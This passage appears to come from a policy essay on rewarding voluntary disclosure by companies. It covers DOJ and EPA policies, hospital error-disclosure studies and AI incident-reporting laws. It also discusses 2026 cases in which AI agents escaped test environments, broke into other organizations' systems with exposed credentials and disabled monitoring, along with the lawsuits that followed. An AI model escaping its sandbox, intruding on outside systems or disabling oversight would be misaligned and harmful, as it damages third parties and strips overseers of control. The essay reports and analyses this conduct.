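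The Justice Department's policy for companies does take the fix into account. Under the version its Criminal Division adopted in May 2025, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses a crime, cooperates fully and fixes the problem in good time, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims. A company that did not disclose can get up to 50% off its fine for cooperating and fixing the problem. This discount is the same as the late discount in the example, but the reward for coming forward is much larger here because the company avoids a conviction.

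A disclosure counts as voluntary only if the company makes it before an imminent threat of exposure and had no existing duty to make it. When an employee reports a crime to both the company and the government, the company can still qualify if it reports the crime within 120 days of hearing from the employee.

These policies cover only what the government can demand. They don't stop an injured person from suing, so in the example they could reduce F but not L. They probably work best where the victim is the public at large and no individual has a large claim.

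### What happened when companies and hospitals disclosed

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied companies that used the EPA's audit policy. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), they found that industrial sites were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's model, in which nobody reports if there is no chance of being caught.

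Their *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) compared sites that had disclosed with similar sites that had not, before and after the disclosures. The disclosers' compliance and environmental performance improved. Regulators also shifted inspections away from these sites, which the improvement suggests was justified. But companies that choose to disclose may have better managers, and matching sites on their past records can't fully correct for that. In a third study, published in 2010, Short and Toffel found that companies were less likely to follow through on promises to police themselves if they had poor records, and more likely to if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions.

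None of this research measures whether disclosure led to more private lawsuits. Hospitals provide better evidence on that, because they often know about a mistake before the patient does.

The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors in 2001, and offering compensation when it judged its care was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) examined 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The average cost of a lawsuit fell from about $406,000 to $228,000.

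A similar fall in L, the compensation, would almost close the gap in the example. If disclosure reduced L from 40 to 22.5, disclosure would cost about 11.2, compared with 11 for silence. But the Michigan study had no comparison hospitals, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in the state during part of the period. A 2018 study of four Massachusetts hospitals with similar programs had less dramatic results but is more convincing because it used comparison hospitals. It found that trends in new claims improved at some of the four hospitals and that liability did not worsen at any of them.

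Apology laws seem to have had a different effect. Most US states have passed one, and they keep a doctor's apology out of evidence in a malpractice trial, much as Rule 407 keeps out a repair. Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, used an insurer's records covering 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty over eight years. The laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment among doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, but had no substantial effect for surgeons. McMichael and colleagues suggest that an apology can tell a patient about an error they would otherwise never have discovered, and the patient can then look for other evidence to use in court. Surgical errors may be more obvious, so an apology for one reveals less.

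An earlier study by Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu found that apology laws led to smaller payments in cases of serious, lasting injury, so the evidence on apology laws themselves is also mixed.

The hospital programs and the apology laws differ in what they offer the patient. Michigan investigated the error and offered money when it thought it owed some, while an apology law only keeps the doctor's words from being used as evidence. If this difference explains the conflicting results, making an AI developer's disclosures inadmissible might not encourage them much. In the example, with the fine waived, the rule would have to reduce the chance of paying compensation after disclosure from 50% to below 27.5%. That would be hard if people sue because of the information itself. A developer that disclosed a flaw and offered to compensate the people it had hurt would be closer to the Michigan program,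 though it would first have to identify them.

### Laws that require AI developers to report incidents

Lawmakers can also require disclosure instead of rewarding it. Three laws do this for the most capable AI models.

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
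| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
| The EU's AI Act | "Without undue delay", which the code of practice turns into 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In the example, closing the gap required a $30 million penalty for concealment. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would add only $0.3 million to the average cost of staying silent, given a 30% chance of being caught. The European maximum is at least €30 million for any company with more than €1 billion in annual revenue, so it could change a large developer's decision. American developers may still report flaws to obey the law and protect their reputations, but the penalties alone give them little reason to.

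SB 53 reduces one risk of reporting by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law, so a family's lawyer couldn't get the report just by asking the state. The lawyer could still demand the developer's own test results and messages in a lawsuit, unless a privilege protected them.

If American AI laws copied the Justice Department's definition of a voluntary disclosure, a developer would get no credit for a report that the law already required. That is reasonable, but a developer should still get credit for doing more than the law requires, such as reporting an incident in two days instead of 15 or searching its old logs for similar incidents.

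The reporting duties are also narrow. Under SB 53, a developer generally has to report a model that escapes its control only if the model kills or injures someone. It also has to report a model that deceives it to get around controls, but only if there is a materially increased risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's computers and steals data might not qualify, so its developer might be free to decide whether to tell anyone.

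### Researchers who find flaws from outside

Staying silent about a flaw is riskier for a developer when outside researchers might find and reveal it. In the example, if the fine is waived and the other numbers stay the same, disclosure is cheaper than silence once the chance of paying compensation after staying silent rises from 20% to more than 42.5%.

Researchers also take legal risks. Many developers' terms of service forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a researcher who tests those safeguards may lose their account or be threatened with a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend people who do this research in good faith. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research as computer crime. That policy doesn't bind private companies, and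 testing whether a chatbot encourages suicide probably doesn't count as security research.

Researchers normally give a company time to fix a security flaw before they publish it. Some AI flaws need the same treatment, because a description of how to defeat a safeguard can help people misuse the model until the developer repairs it. But the developer shouldn't be able to delay publication forever.

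Giving credit only for flaws a company found by itself would discourage companies from listening to these researchers. If a researcher's private warning that an age check doesn't work already disqualified the developer from a discount, the developer would have less reason to report the flaw to the regulator. A better rule would have the warning start a deadline for reporting the flaw, as an employee's report does under the Justice Department's policy.

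### The agent disclosures of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. OpenAI was the first, but its victim, Hugging Face, had already announced on July 16 that it had stopped an attack by an autonomous agent and reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

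OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had noticed the unusual activity. A week later it added that its models had also used exposed credentials to access four accounts on other services during the same incident, and a few more during other tests. It was notifying the owners of those services.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review prompted by OpenAI's announcement. On July 23, Anthropic started searching 141,006 test runs for similar behavior and stopped its cybersecurity tests. By July 24 it had found that Claude models had broken into three organizations, in incidents dating back to April. It notified them on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organizations it had reached had not noticed anything.

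On August 6 Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. SHOOTonline's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular, a testing company that had also run the tests in Anthropic's three incidents. After Anthropic disclosed its incidents, Meta may have thought its own was more likely to come out.

OpenAI's disclosure therefore had a benefit that the formula leaves out. It led Anthropic to find break-ins that the victims didn't know about, and the victims could then start repairing the damage. OpenAI gained nothing from this, so it had less reason to disclose than the public had to want disclosure.

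The EPA's audit policy doesn't apply to AI, but its conditions show how differently the two companies might fare under a rule like it.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Found and disclosed before others would probably have found it | Probably met for the organizations that had noticed nothing | Doubtful, because Hugging Face had found the attack and gone to law enforcement |
| Disclosed within 21 days of discovery | Met if the clock starts on July 24, six days before publication | Depends on whether earlier warning signs start the clock |

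In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI acknowledged that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Under the EPA's definition, the 21 days could have started when an employee first had good reason to suspect a breakout.

Anthropic could also have found its incidents sooner, since the earliest were three months old when it found them. It acknowledged that closer monitoring and more thorough log reviews could have helped. A rule that counts time only from when a company discovers a problem is lenient toward companies that don't look for problems.

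Early accounts are often incomplete even when a company is trying to be open. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, which the company disclosed on September 9. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. If a regulator withdrew credit whenever the first account left something out, companies would delay disclosure until they were certain, which could take months. The regulator should instead require prompt corrections.

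The companies also gave outside reviewers different amounts of freedom. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They published 91 pages, but the one-week window presumably excluded warning signs from several weeks earlier. Anthropic agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period of its incidents and speak to employees, who could share confidential information. A regulator could reasonably give more credit for an independent review whose limits the company didn't choose.

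### Lawsuits and investigations after the disclosures

The official response began within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. On August 3, 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests until it could show it could run them safely. In the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), Bird accused the company of playing down the breach and being vague about it.

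Eight states sued in October, mainly over claims about ChatGPT's safety, and also cited what Bernard and Hendrix call OpenAI's "own recent admissions" about the Hugging Face attack. Iowa added a separate legal claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

California's suit in November relied even more on what OpenAI had disclosed. OpenAI officials gave the attorney general's office the figure of more than 80 incidents, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs of escaping agents in the weeks before the attack, an allegation that closely resembles what the company had acknowledged in August. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the complaint also mentions OpenAI's statement in early October that agents inside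 the company had disabled monitoring.

The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post about Euronews reporting. Bloomberg then reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing to formally investigate both companies, possibly starting in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

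The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test. If it doesn't, the companies publicly disclosed incidents that European law may not have required them to report, and an investigation followed anyway. Even if it does, Article 101 doesn't guarantee either company a lower fine for coming forward.

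### Whether the companies were punished for disclosing

OpenAI published a detailed report on its own failures, and within three months a state sued it over much the same ones. Anthropic told organizations about break-ins they hadn't noticed, and it may now face the same investigation as OpenAI. A cautious lawyer at another AI company might therefore advise the company to fix its test environment, notify any victims privately and publish nothing.

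The opposite reading is that disclosure worked as intended. Regulators can't supervise tests they don't know about, and they needn't ignore a danger because the company responsible described it first. On this view, the states are suing over the break-ins and what OpenAI told the public about its safety, and its reports are just evidence of both. California also alleges that OpenAI disclosed too little, answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organizations affected. If the state proves its allegation, OpenAI will have been sued partly for withholding information.

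The second reading seems more accurate for OpenAI, which had little chance of staying hidden. Hugging Face had the traces of the attack and had gone to law enforcement, so if OpenAI had stayed silent, it might have faced the same lawsuits and an accusation of a cover-up. In the formula, p and b were already high.

The first reading fits Anthropic better, because its victims hadn't noticed. The US state suits described here don't name Anthropic, which may be because it came forward early, but there are other possible explanations. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to get out, while Anthropic's used an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake. OpenAI was also fighting many lawsuits over ChatGPT already. And Anthropic might not have been able to keep the problem secret for long, since its testing partner would have known about it. Anthropic's *Improving our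 alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions by a Claude model in its own tests on August 4.

So far, there is little evidence that the lawsuits have stopped companies from publishing. About a month after its October statement, OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to Boone's account of California's complaint. That was probably after the eight states had sued, and California promptly cited the research too. But outsiders see only what companies choose to publish, so they couldn't easily tell if a developer had started withholding smaller incidents.

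A discount on fines would do little to change OpenAI's position in California. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, that would come to $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger total. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the conduct, and it wants a court order changing how the company operates. To reward early disclosure in a case like this, an attorney general would have to ease those demands, for example by accepting a less intrusive order for a company that had found the problem itself and opened its records to an independent reviewer.

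### Cruise's incomplete account of a crash

The case of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows what can happen when a company discloses an incident but leaves out the worst part. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. It then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise had to report the crash to federal regulators, so the disclosure was not voluntary. Its first report left out the dragging. Law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met with regulators on October 3. Employees played a video of the crash at meetings, meaning to let it "speak for itself", and didn't mention the dragging aloud. A poor internet connection disrupted some showings. The firm blamed poor leadership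 and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators.

On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company's cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software that had made the car pull over, but this later fix did not restore regulators' trust.

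Cruise later paid $112,500 to settle with California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. These payments total about $2.1 million, far less than losing its permits cost the company. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The missing facts did not cause all of that loss. Even if Cruise had given a full account immediately, California might have suspended its permits just because a robotaxi had dragged an injured woman. General Motors also cited cost and growing competition when it gave up the business. But by leaving out the dragging, Cruise shifted the question from one piece of software to whether regulators could believe the company.

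Cruise needed a permit to put its cars on the road, so California could stop it within weeks, and the size of its loss depended on that power. American regulators don't have the same power over chatbots. OpenAI doesn't need a permit to release a model or test an agent, so California had to ask a court to make it change.
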